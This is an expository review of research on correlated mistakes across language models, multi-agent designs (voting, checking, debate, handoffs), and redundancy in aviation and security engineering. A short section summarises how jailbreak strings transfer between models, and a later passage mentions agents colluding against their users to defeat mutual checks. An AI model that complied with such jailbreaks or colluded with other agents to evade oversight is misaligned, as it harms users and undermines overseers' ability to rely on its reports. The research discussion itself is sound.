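Kim and colleagues found that when two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 7.6 percentage points more often if they had the same architecture label. Models with different labels can still share a basic design, since most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw directly on earlier words. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a running summary of the earlier text.

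Goel and colleagues compared a Mamba model from the Falcon family with a Falcon transformer and with Llama, a transformer from another company. The table gives their corrected measure of similarity, where 0 means the models are independent.

| | Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | Falcon Mamba and Llama | Falcon transformer and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
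| After instruction tuning | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The Mamba model was less similar to Llama than the Falcon transformer was, so architecture may have made some difference. But after tuning, Mamba was more similar to Llama than the two transformers had been to each other before tuning. This supports the view of Goel and colleagues that training can matter more than architecture, although they tested only a few models, and Mamba and the Falcon transformer may have been trained on different data.

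*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared Mamba models with Pythia transformers of similar sizes, trained on the same text split into word pieces in the same way. The largest pair, with 2.8 billion parameters each, answered 200 obscure factual questions. Each model got only three right, and both made factual errors on the same 182 questions.

The test was too hard to show that architecture makes no difference. Pythia made 187 factual errors and Mamba 195, so about 182 would have coincided even if the two models' errors had been independent. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that both models did too badly to rule out a smaller effect of architecture.

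In their other, more informative experiment, they gave the models passages containing a planted falsehood, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then asked about it. The larger Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and the matching Mamba model in 566. The difference remained for facts that both models had given correctly without the passage. Mamba could also use true statements in a passage to answer questions it otherwise got wrong, so it wasn't just failing to read the passages.

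Architecture therefore affected how the models responded to misleading text. But both models repeated the falsehood in 560 cases, or 84%, so pairing them would have been a weak defence. The gap was much wider at 1.4 billion parameters, where Pythia repeated the falsehood 96% of the time in the longer passages and Mamba 29%.

Models with similar internal workings can still make different mistakes, because they may use the same concepts differently. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports that Mamba and Pythia had nearly identical internal features, the patterns of activity that represent concepts.

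The main gap in this evidence is the lack of a controlled comparison of large, capable models that differ only in architecture. There also seems to be no comparable test of diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one word at a time.

### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

Engineers would ideally choose diverse models before knowing which questions they will get wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this by comparing how 38 models answered 100 open-ended prompts. They used a file-compression program, which saves space by exploiting patterns. If C(x) is the compressed size of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined together, the distance between them is

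(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, if two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately but 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. Answers that share more patterns have a smaller distance.

Two answers may also seem close because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the characters in each answer, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that the new distance predicted. The remainder depends on the order of the characters.

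They then counted how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Because some wrong answers are common, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair would match by chance. Pairs whose open-ended answers differed more in structure shared fewer mistakes on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in what the answers meant. The average correlation was −0.216, which accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation. It weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 with better measures of meaning, and also weakened with some other compression programs. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes after controlling for differences in structure.

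Using the measure to choose groups of models slightly improved the results of voting. Of the 501,942 possible groups of five models, Tieman and Markou took the 200 most diverse and compared them with equally capable groups. By majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6. On the remaining questions, no three models agreed. An engineer could use this method without listing possible failures, but the tests covered only questions with known answers, so they do not show whether it would work for new kinds of failure.

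Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors by asking two models about a pair of claims that cannot both be true, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the tester can tell this without knowing which claim is false. In their tests of the models' written answers, this revealed between 30% and 78% of the cases where both models accepted a false claim. The method misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

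### Attacks that work on several models

Even if two models rarely make the same errors on ordinary questions, an attacker can search for the few inputs that make both fail. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a picture altered to fool one neural network could also fool another trained on different pictures. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made openly available language models comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on commercial models, although much less often on Claude. One of the open models was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may partly explain why attacks developed on it worked so well on OpenAI's models.

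*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how much of a model's vulnerability comes from its particular training run. The experiment used billion-parameter models. Some shared a pretrained base model and differed only in the random choices made during later training. Others came from base models pretrained separately with the same recipe.

Models with the same base were more alike in which prompts broke them than models with different bases. Repeating the pretraining with the same random starting point and data order did not reproduce this similarity, apparently because small differences in the hardware's calculations changed the result. The correlation between repeated runs in which prompts broke them was 0.84, only slightly higher than between runs with different random choices. Pretraining a new base model therefore adds some diversity even with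 an identical recipe, but most of the vulnerability remains shared. A company that fine-tunes one base model into several products should expect many attacks that work on one product to work on the others.

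## Do several AI agents fail less than one?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps, such as searching the web, running programs or sending messages. Agents built on similar models are likely to share mistakes, as models do when they answer questions separately. But agents also use one another's work, so one may catch another's mistake or rely on it.

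*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose agents plan its supply chain. The forecasting agent misreads a sales chart and reports 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent then orders materials for the higher figure, the production agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books lorries and warehouses. Those three agents do their jobs correctly. Whether adding more agents would prevent this depends on what those agents do.

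### Agents that vote

The manufacturer could have five agents read the chart and use the figure that most of them report. This catches a misreading that only one or two of them make. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that if each agent is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the agents err independently. Patel and colleagues justify this by giving each agent a different random seed and different sampling settings. But repeated answers from one model tend to contain the same errors, so if the model misreads that style of chart, most of its copies probably will too.

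*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the dependence between copies of an agent by assuming that, with probability ρ, they all succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they act independently. If each copy fails with probability ε, adding copies cannot bring the failure rate of their vote below ρε. With ε = 5.5% and ρ = 0.12, this limit is about 0.7%. Under other kinds of dependence with the same correlation, it could be as high as 3.1%.

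Voting can also introduce new mistakes. Patel and colleagues' system groups answers by meaning before counting them, and this kind of grouping could put "10.5K" and "105K" together because they look similar.

It also matters which agent the company copies. Suppose the forecasting and purchasing agents each make a mistake 5% of the time, independently. The plan then goes wrong 9.75% of the time. If three purchasing agents vote, their error rate falls to 0.7%, but the plan still goes wrong 5.7% of the time. Even a thousand purchasing agents would not bring the plan's error rate below 5%, because whenever the forecast is wrong, they all receive it and agree on the wrong order. If three agents vote at each stage, the plan's error rate falls to 1.4%.

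### Agents that check

A checking agent can catch the forecasting error if it looks at the chart, but not if it only compares the order with the forecast, because those two match.

Suppose an agent fails on 10% of tasks, a checker detects 80% of these failures, and the agent retries the tasks where a failure was detected, again failing 10% of the time. The checker misses failures on 2% of tasks and the retries fail on another 0.8%, so the total failure rate is 2.8%. If half the failures have a cause that also misleads the checker, it detects only 40% of all failures and the total rises to 6.4%. Both totals assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer. A real checker may do so, and the agent may then replace the correct answer with a wrong one.

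Checks are often superficial in practice. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 1,600 records of runs by seven popular multi-agent systems. In one run, agents wrote a chess program, and the checker confirmed that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure by closely studying 150 runs, but they don't claim that the list is complete. About 44% of the failures they recorded, such as agents repeating steps or not recognizing when to stop, came from the system's design. Another 32% came from poor coordination between agents, and 24% from missing or faulty checks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an engineer can't tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 kinds of failure is most likely.

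Checking remains a weakness in some newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to agents' investigations and found incorrect checking in 66% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 14% of successful ones. The figures for Kimi K2 were 83% and 43%. Difficult tasks may cause both bad checks and failed runs, so these figures don't prove that better checking would have prevented the failures. Failures can also be hard to notice. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that multi-agent runs often finish with a wrong result and no error message.

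### Agents that debate

In a debate, agents see one another's answers and may change their own. An agent that misread the chart could then correct itself, but it could also persuade the others to accept its misreading.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models work together on 7,300 tasks, of which 3,543 ended in a wrong answer. In their data, the initial majority was right on 54% of general-knowledge questions, and the group's final answer was right on 66%. On ethics questions, accuracy fell from 70.5% for the initial majority to 61.5% for the final answer. Agents who started in a correct minority on ethics questions changed the outcome in 2% of cases and failed to in 29%.

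Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. But the agents held on to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed debates, compared with 8% of successful ones. Part of this difference is almost true by definition, since a group that never corrects its misunderstanding will usually give a wrong answer.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but groups more often ignored a correct minority. Letting agents look up evidence helped much more. It cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts.

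### Agents that divide a task

A company may instead split a long job among several agents, partly because language models often become less accurate as they have more text to keep track of. An agent that takes over partway through can start with a short note from the previous agent instead of the whole history, although the note may leave out something important.

Researchers disagree about whether using several agents is worthwhile. Anchan and Sen describe a proof by Tran and Kiela that, with equal computation, an agent that makes perfect use of its whole history does at least as well as a chain of agents passing summaries. A summary can't contain more information about the task than the history it came from. But real agents don't make perfect use of long histories, so Anchan and Sen ask when a fresh start helps more than the handoff hurts.

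Their model measures failure as −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the chance of failing at a step. This is close to ε when ε is small, and it lets them add up the steps. Suppose each step adds k tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), each token adds λ to the failure measure, a handoff note is s tokens long, and each handoff costs h. At step t, an agent working alone has k(t − 1) − s more tokens to deal with than an agent that has just taken over. Over L steps, the total advantage of handing off after every step is

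(L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h)

This is positive when

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

For example, suppose agents check a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens. If a note has 300 tokens, λ is 0.000005 and h is 0.02, the right-hand side is 21.5. One agent is therefore better for ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of agents is better for longer ones.

Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, though. If each agent handles m transactions, the growing history adds about λkm/2 per transaction and the handoff adds h/m. The sum is smallest when m = √(2h/(λk)), which is about 4.5 here.

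Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model, on 100 ledgers of each length. They used measurements from single agents and separate handoff tests to predict how often each arrangement would get every transaction right and pass on its balance unchanged. The table leaves out percentage fees.

| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Five transactions per agent: predicted | Five transactions per agent: observed |
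|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Dividing the work helped at every length tested, but the agents still failed on 89% of the longest ledgers. The model predicted that dividing would start to help at about 10 transactions, but the experiment included no ledgers that short. The estimated harm from handoffs was also very uncertain, and its range included zero. Anchan and Sen settled some details of their analysis only after finishing the runs.

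The fees show how errors pass from one agent to the next. Each fee was a percentage of the current balance, so an agent that received a wrong balance would usually get the fee wrong even if its arithmetic was correct. After the fiftieth transaction, the agents got only 3 of 55 fees wrong when the previous balance was right, but 283 of 340 when it was wrong. Having several copies of the last agent vote on the fee would have corrected few of those 283 errors.

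Handoffs can work very well when the note contains everything the next agent needs. Meyerson and colleagues divided a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves disks between pegs, into about a million single moves. Agents voted on each move and completed the puzzle without a mistake. Each handoff gave the position of every disk, but few business tasks can be described so completely in a note. If each handoff had even a one in 100,000 chance of losing something essential, a million moves would succeed only about once in 22,000 attempts, however good the voting was.

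### Comparing the designs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest controlled comparison. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and groups had the same tools and a similar computing budget. The table gives approximate failure rates on five of the six sets of tasks.

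| Task | One agent | Separate agents, no vote | Agents with a coordinator | Agents that debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 65% | 45% | 37% | 39% |
| Web research | 68% | 79% | 68% | 65% |
| Office work | 37% | 44% | 38% | 34% |
| Fixing software | 48% | 56% | 49% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 43% | 83% | 72% | 67% |

Financial analysis divides easily into separate tasks. One agent can read news about a merger while another reads company filings, and the coordinator can combine and check what they find. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe and moving the stone into place. A group assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The messages between them used up computation that they needed for the task.

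Across all six sets of tasks, using several agents lowered the success rate by an average of 0.3%, with results ranging from an 81% improvement to a 70% decline. Extra agents tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though there were exceptions, such as when agents debated on office tasks. The strongest models in the study included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models succeed alone on more of these tasks, so they may gain less from working on them in groups, though they may also coordinate better.

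The study reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure estimates, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers the agents give. When Kim, Gu and colleagues count failed tasks instead, they put the increase at only 1.1 to 1.3 times. The system also joined the separate agents' outputs together without a vote, so we can learn little about voting from their poor results.

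Coordinators reduced some errors and added others. A single agent lost information from an earlier step in 16% to 25% of cases, but with a coordinator this fell to 8%. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, can't occur with one agent, but they occurred in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator, 3.2% with debate, and 12.4% when agents had both a coordinator and direct contact with one another.

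### Failures that arise between agents

A group of agents can fail even when no single agent makes a mistake. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a power grid telling another agent that a damaged substation is "now stable". The first agent means that the substation is no longer about to fail, but the second, which writes public announcements, thinks the repair is finished. It tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a worse blackout.

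In another of their examples, a shop's agents learn that old games consoles have become fashionable. One agent orders a large stock, assuming prices will stay the same, while another raises prices by 250%. Either decision might have been sensible alone, but together they leave the shop with a warehouse full of consoles that nobody will buy. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this problem.

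These agents work for the same organisation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) also considers agents with different owners and goals, and divides the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion makes checking especially hard, because two agents that cooperate against their users can defeat a system that relies on each to report the other.

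### More agents against unknown failures?

One reason to use several agents when nobody knows what will go wrong is that at least one may cope. Wang and colleagues offer some support for this idea. They compare language models with the unreliable parts from which the engineer Qian Xuesen hoped to build reliable systems. They also apply Ashby's law of requisite variety to agents, and a group with different tools and knowledge may have more varied responses than any one member.

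Critics reply that it is dangerous to rely on powerful AI systems to keep one another in check. People would use an AI overseer because they couldn't spot the problems themselves, so if the overseer missed one, they might not find out in time to recover. Even if the designers can answer every difficulty they know about, such as one system becoming much stronger than the other, the plan could still fail because of a difficulty nobody has raised.

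Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. For example, a common type of computer memory adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct any single wrong bit and detect any two, whatever changed them. Critics respond that such memory relies on a well-tested mathematical theory, and that AI oversight has no equivalent. The designer of a memory chip knows exactly what an error is and can measure how often two occur together, but nobody can yet list all the possible errors of an AI overseer or put a reliable limit on how many overseers will fail at once.

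A theory like this isn't always necessary. People kept copies of important documents long before anyone had a theory of error correction, but they could usually read the copies and see where two differed. An AI overseer is therefore easier to justify when people can check its warnings, even if they could not have found the problems without it.

Others defend using several AI systems by arguing that weaker parties do better when stronger ones compete for their support, as customers do when companies compete. On this view, people who would otherwise run two copies of one system should run two different systems and favour whichever serves them better. This works only if people have something to offer or withhold and can tell which system is more helpful. Both conditions plausibly hold for today's agents, but they could fail if AI systems became much more capable than the people choosing between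 them.

A simple calculation shows what an engineer would need to know. Suppose one agent fails on a share p of tasks. Adding a second prevents a share q of these failures, but causes new failures on a share r of all tasks. The pair fails less often only if

pq > r

If p is 10% and q is one half, the second agent helps as long as it causes new failures on less than 5% of tasks. If p is 1%, the limit is 0.5%. This may partly explain why extra agents helped less on tasks that single agents already did well.

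The engineer knows neither q nor r for unlisted failures, and that ignorance alone is not a reason to add agents. Extra copies of the same agent are the hardest to justify, because an unknown weakness in the model probably affects them all. A different model may lack that weakness, but the evidence that mixing models helps is weak. Pitre and colleagues found that groups using a single model more often failed to correct their mistakes, while mixed groups had more trouble communicating. In a small web-research test by Kim, Gu and colleagues, mixed groups with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than groups made up only of the stronger model. Mixed groups that debated did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger members.

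There is a stronger argument for adding an agent that uses different evidence from the others and can raise an alarm but not change their work. For example, the manufacturer could have an agent compare every large order with the previous year's sales. It would catch the order based on the misread chart, and also an absurd order whose cause nobody had thought of. It would raise some false alarms and miss wrong orders of ordinary size.

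## How does redundancy that improves a system differ from redundancy that shows it is sound?

A manufacturer might add an agent to check large orders because it wants fewer bad orders (the performance argument for redundancy) or evidence to show an insurer that the system is sound (the epistemic argument), but one agent may not achieve both.

Downer describes how engineers came to use redundancy both to improve systems and to show that they are sound. Von Neumann proposed majority voting as a way to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Engineers later noticed that duplication also helped them calculate reliability. If tests show that each of two parts fails with probability 0.0001, and either can do the job alone, an engineer can multiply the figures and claim a failure probability of 0.00000001 without testing the pair.

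Aviation regulators rely on redundancy as evidence that a system is sound because bench tests cannot show that it meets their limit of one failure in a billion hours. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes the official method of assessing a new aircraft as testing the parts and then multiplying the results.

### The circle

To claim with 95% confidence that a part fails less than once in 10,000 demands, the engineer needs 30,000 tests without a failure. Testing both parts takes 60,000. Testing the pair directly against the target of one failure in 100 million demands would take 300 million, so she avoids nearly all of those tests by testing the parts separately and multiplying their failure rates.

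But she may multiply the two failure rates only if part B is no more likely than usual to fail when part A fails. To test this, she has to count how often B fails when A fails. Showing that B fails less than once in 10,000 of these cases takes 30,000 failures of A. Since A fails about once in 10,000 demands, she would have to wait for about 300 million demands, which is as many as she was trying to avoid running.

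Unless she can assume that the two parts fail independently, her 60,000 tests show only that the pair is at least as reliable as its better part, which supports a claim of one failure in 10,000.

She could make a weaker assumption, such as that at most 1% of A's failures also affect B. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The pair would then fail about once in a million demands, which is 100 times worse than independence predicts but still 100 times better than one part. Checking the 1% limit would take about 300 failures of A, or three million demands. She may find that many failures in old maintenance records for a common type of pump, but a new program has no such records.

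Building the parts differently may reduce the shared fraction, but she still needs evidence of how small it is. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, call independence "impossible to believe a priori" and suggest that people worry too much about it. They calculate that when Knight and Leveson's programs are paired across the two universities, the pairs fail together 30 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The pairs still fail together 64 times less often than a single program fails, which benefits a user even though the failures are not independent.

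### Failures common enough to count

Redundancy can both improve a system and show that it is sound if the reliability target is modest. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor on a car with two brake circuits, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the circuits are independent, both fail together one time in 100.

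An engineer could check on a test track whether a car's two circuits fail independently. If each fails in one trial in ten, she should see about ten double failures in 1,000 trials if they are independent and about 100 if they always fail together. The second circuit makes the car safer, and she can measure by how much. Such tests make it easy to check the estimate she would get by multiplying the two failure rates, but they also make that estimate mostly unnecessary, because they measure directly how often both circuits fail.

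### Better systems without proof

More often, redundancy probably improves a system by an amount nobody can establish. According to Downer, Fukushima's safety assessments relied on mistaken assumptions about whether the backup generators would fail independently. The generators could still have been worth having, since a backup that fails in the same tsunami as the main supply may work in a storm.

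Popov and colleagues distinguish deciding what to build from judging a finished product. A developer choosing a method can't be sure how the program will turn out, because the same method can produce a good program on one project and a bad one on the next. Suppose each project has a one-in-ten chance of producing a program that fails more than once in 1,000 demands. If the developer runs two projects separately and the system works whenever either program does, the pair can fail that often only if both programs do, and the chance of that is one in 100.

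This calculation also multiplies two probabilities, but it assumes that the projects are independent, not that the programs' failures are. Even if the worse program fails every time the better one does, the pair is as good as the better program. A misleading specification could still spoil both projects, so they may not be independent, but this assumption is much easier to defend than the claim that the same inputs are never difficult for both programs.

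Diversity therefore helps protect against one very bad program, and using two different methods also helps protect against a very bad method. Suppose one method produces an unacceptable program 1% of the time and the other 10% of the time, but the developer doesn't know which is which. If she uses one of each, the chance that both programs are unacceptable is 0.1%. If she tosses a coin to choose the method for each program, the chance is 0.3%. Even if she picked the better method 70% of the time, it would be 0.14%. Using one method twice is the better choice only if she is fairly sure which method is better.

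These results don't carry over neatly to a majority vote, which can be wrong more often than any one of its programs.

A regulator who has to approve a finished pair needs more than good odds. She could start from the one-in-100 figure, but she would then want tests of that particular pair. She also can't simply reuse a figure from Knight and Leveson's experiment. Popov and colleagues imagine programs 100 times more reliable than the students'. If pairs of these still failed 30 times as often as independence predicts, they would fail about once in a billion demands. If they were still 64 times more reliable than a single program, they would fail about once in ten million. The experiment doesn't show which ratio, if either, would stay the same.

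### Better evidence about the same system

A company could also run a second program alongside the first, record every disagreement, and never use the second program's answers. The system would fail as often as before, but the company would know more about the system.

Suppose the programs disagree on 20 of 10,000 inputs. At least one of them was wrong each time, so between them they made at least 20 mistakes. This is true whether or not their failures are independent, and the company can work it out without knowing any of the right answers.

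If the programs never disagree, the company learns less, because they may have made the same mistakes. The first program's failure rate is at most

rate of disagreement + rate at which both give the same wrong answer

The company can measure the first term, but to bound the second it needs some reason to think that shared mistakes are rare, which raises the problem of independence again. Comparing the two programs can therefore prove that at least one is unreliable, but it cannot prove that either is reliable just because they agree.

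Sometimes a design choice improves only the formal claim that a system is reliable. An aircraft with redundant parts needs something to decide which part to trust. If a machine decides, the manufacturer has to show that the machine is extremely reliable. If the pilot decides, the manufacturer can leave the problem out of its calculation, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses the crew separately. Downer observes that giving the decision to the pilot need not make the aeroplane any safer.

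### Safer on paper

Redundancy can also improve the calculated figure while making the system more dangerous. Downer imagines an aircraft whose engines each fail on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The engines fail independently, and the aircraft can fly on a single engine unless one explodes.

On any flight, then, each engine has a 1% chance of exploding and a 9% chance of stopping without doing other damage. With n engines, the chance of disaster is

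1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

Here 1 − 0.99ⁿ is the chance that at least one engine explodes, and 0.09ⁿ is the chance that they all stop without exploding. The table compares this with a calculation that ignores explosions.

| Engines | Chance of disaster, ignoring explosions | Actual chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.9% |

Someone who ignored explosions would conclude that four engines are 100 times safer than two. In fact they are about 40% more dangerous.

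Real engines are far more reliable, which makes extra ones harder to justify. Let p be the chance that an engine fails and e the share of failures that destroy the aircraft. When both are small, a third engine adds about pe to the risk and removes about p², so it does harm if e is greater than p. If an engine fails on one flight in 10,000, a third engine is worthwhile only if fewer than about one failure in 10,000 destroys the aircraft. Boeing used this kind of analysis, with its own figures, to conclude that the 777 would be safer with two engines than with more.

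An exploding engine can also disable other redundant systems. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, and the designs of their power sources differed. The industry had considered it impossible to lose all three.

Downer worries that regulators encourage this kind of mistake. If they demand a number, and redundancy is the easiest way to produce one, manufacturers have a reason to add parts even where simplicity would be safer. His *On Audits and Airplanes* (2011) argues that such calculations influence an aircraft's design as well as describing it. The 777 shows that manufacturers can resist this pressure when they include destructive failures in the calculation, but they can only include failures they have thought of.

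### Voters and hidden faults

Redundant parts usually need another part to manage them. When an airliner's engine fails, for example, an electronic supervisor detects the failure, cuts the fuel and adjusts the rudder. If this supervisor makes a mistake, it can cause an accident that a simpler aircraft would have avoided.

Suppose three parts each fail independently on 1% of demands, and a voter that takes the majority fails on 0.1%. The system then fails on about 0.13% of demands. Using five parts lowers this to 0.101%, and no number of parts can bring it below 0.1%.

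Many systems rely on a single mechanism, called a voter, to choose between redundant parts. Downer says that manufacturers cannot make the voter redundant, because they would need another voter to choose between the voters, but Schneider's aircraft flap needs no separate voter because it moves whichever way most of its actuators push. A pilot who acts as the voter can also choose wrongly. In 1989, the crew of a British Midland 737 shut down the working engine after the other one failed, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth.

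Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. The Boeing 737's rudder control had a main slide and a reserve slide. In the 1990s, the FAA complained that the reserve slide could fail unnoticed, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods.

How much this matters depends on how often mechanics test the reserve slide. Suppose each slide fails once in 10,000 hours on average. If they test the reserve every ten hours, there is about a 0.05% chance that it is already broken when the main one fails, and the aircraft loses both about once in 20 million hours. If they test the same slides every 1,000 hours, the chance is about 5%, and the aircraft loses both about once in 200,000 hours.

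A voter can hide faults in a similar way, because the system keeps giving the right answer after one part has broken. Engineers can prevent this by having the voter report every disagreement, so that they learn when the system needs repair.

### People who know there is a backup

People, unlike engines, may relax because they have a backup. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan considers proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and warns that more guards might provide less security.

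One danger is that an extra guard could be working with the terrorists. Another is what Sagan calls "social shirking", in which each guard makes less effort because he expects the others to make up for it. A third is that people take bigger risks when they feel safer. In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan says that childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped locking the bottles away.

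He explains the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 in a similar way. Each joint in the booster rockets had two rubber O-rings, so that the second would seal the joint if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would stop the first ring from sealing. Four senior managers at the company that made the boosters had supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, which the cold also affected.

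Other writers blame pressure to launch, or a gradual acceptance of warning signs. Sagan's explanation is compatible with both, since managers under pressure may be especially ready to trust a backup. It also shows how redundancy's real improvement to a system can be undone when people take it, without support, as evidence that the system is sound. Two rings were probably safer than one in the same weather, but the managers' confidence in the second led them to launch in worse weather.

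Bunn (2004) replies in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's calculations depend heavily on numbers he assumed. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If any one guard is enough to stop the attack, two guards succeed 84% of the time, five succeed 56% of the time, and six never succeed. Bunn instead multiplies each guard's chance by 0.85 for every guard added. Five guards then succeed 92% of the time, and even ten succeed 85% of the time.

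The second assumption seems more realistic, because six guards are unlikely to become completely useless. Bunn adds that larger groups can make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if there were more of them. Nobody had data showing which effects were stronger, but Bunn suggests collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already hold.

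Redundant machines can depend on the same people too. On one three-engined Lockheed airliner, the same mechanics serviced every engine and left the seals out of all three. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans now have to use different people for the same job on each engine.

### Three models and a vote

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested both arguments on AI models. They showed three models pictures of European Chemicals Agency web pages for nine chemicals and asked them to list each chemical's hazard statements, such as that it is flammable. Each model read each page ten times. A voter kept each statement that at least two models reported.

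The estimated failure rates in the table assume that 80% of the chemicals in use have more than one hazard statement. Each range shows how the estimate varies with the assumptions made before the test, but not the uncertainty from testing so few chemicals.

| | Wrong answers | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
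| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, predicted from the separate models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 wrong answers. It failed once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, but Qwen had left out a statement that GPT-5-mini had presumably included, so the voting rule turned a right answer into a wrong one.

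Voting did much better than Qwen or Gemini alone but did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini. Luck may also have helped, because all of Gemini's mistakes were on one chemical and all of Qwen's were on three others. If the chemical Gemini got wrong had been one of Qwen's three, the two would have outvoted GPT-5-mini about seven more times.

Tunctürk and colleagues considered shared failures, but only by assuming that some fraction of the best model's failures affect all three models. Since the best model rarely fails, this makes little difference even when the fraction is 100%. The assumption leaves out the more serious possibility that the two weaker models fail together. If Qwen failed every time Gemini did, the vote would be no better than Gemini alone.

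They conclude that using more agents gives "a more defensible reliability claim", though not necessarily a more reliable system. Their figures do not support the conclusion that the claim is more defensible. Someone who deploys GPT-5-mini can claim a failure rate of at most 3.6%, whereas someone who deploys the vote can claim at most 6.2% based on the separate models' results, or 5.0% based on the vote's own results. The claim about the vote also depends on the voter, the rule for missing answers and the chance that models fail together. If the voter failed on 5% of demands, most of the vote's advantage over Gemini would disappear.

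However, the evidence for preferring GPT-5-mini to the vote is weak, because nine chemicals are too few to distinguish them. When Tunctürk and colleagues treated each chemical as a single test, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–34%, and the predicted range for the vote widened to 5–41%.

Voting would be easier to defend if the developer had to choose before testing anything. A model picked at random from the three would have an expected failure rate of 14% to 18%, so voting protects well against the risk of picking Qwen. Popov and colleagues found the same benefit in diverse programs, but it shrinks once tests have shown which model is best.

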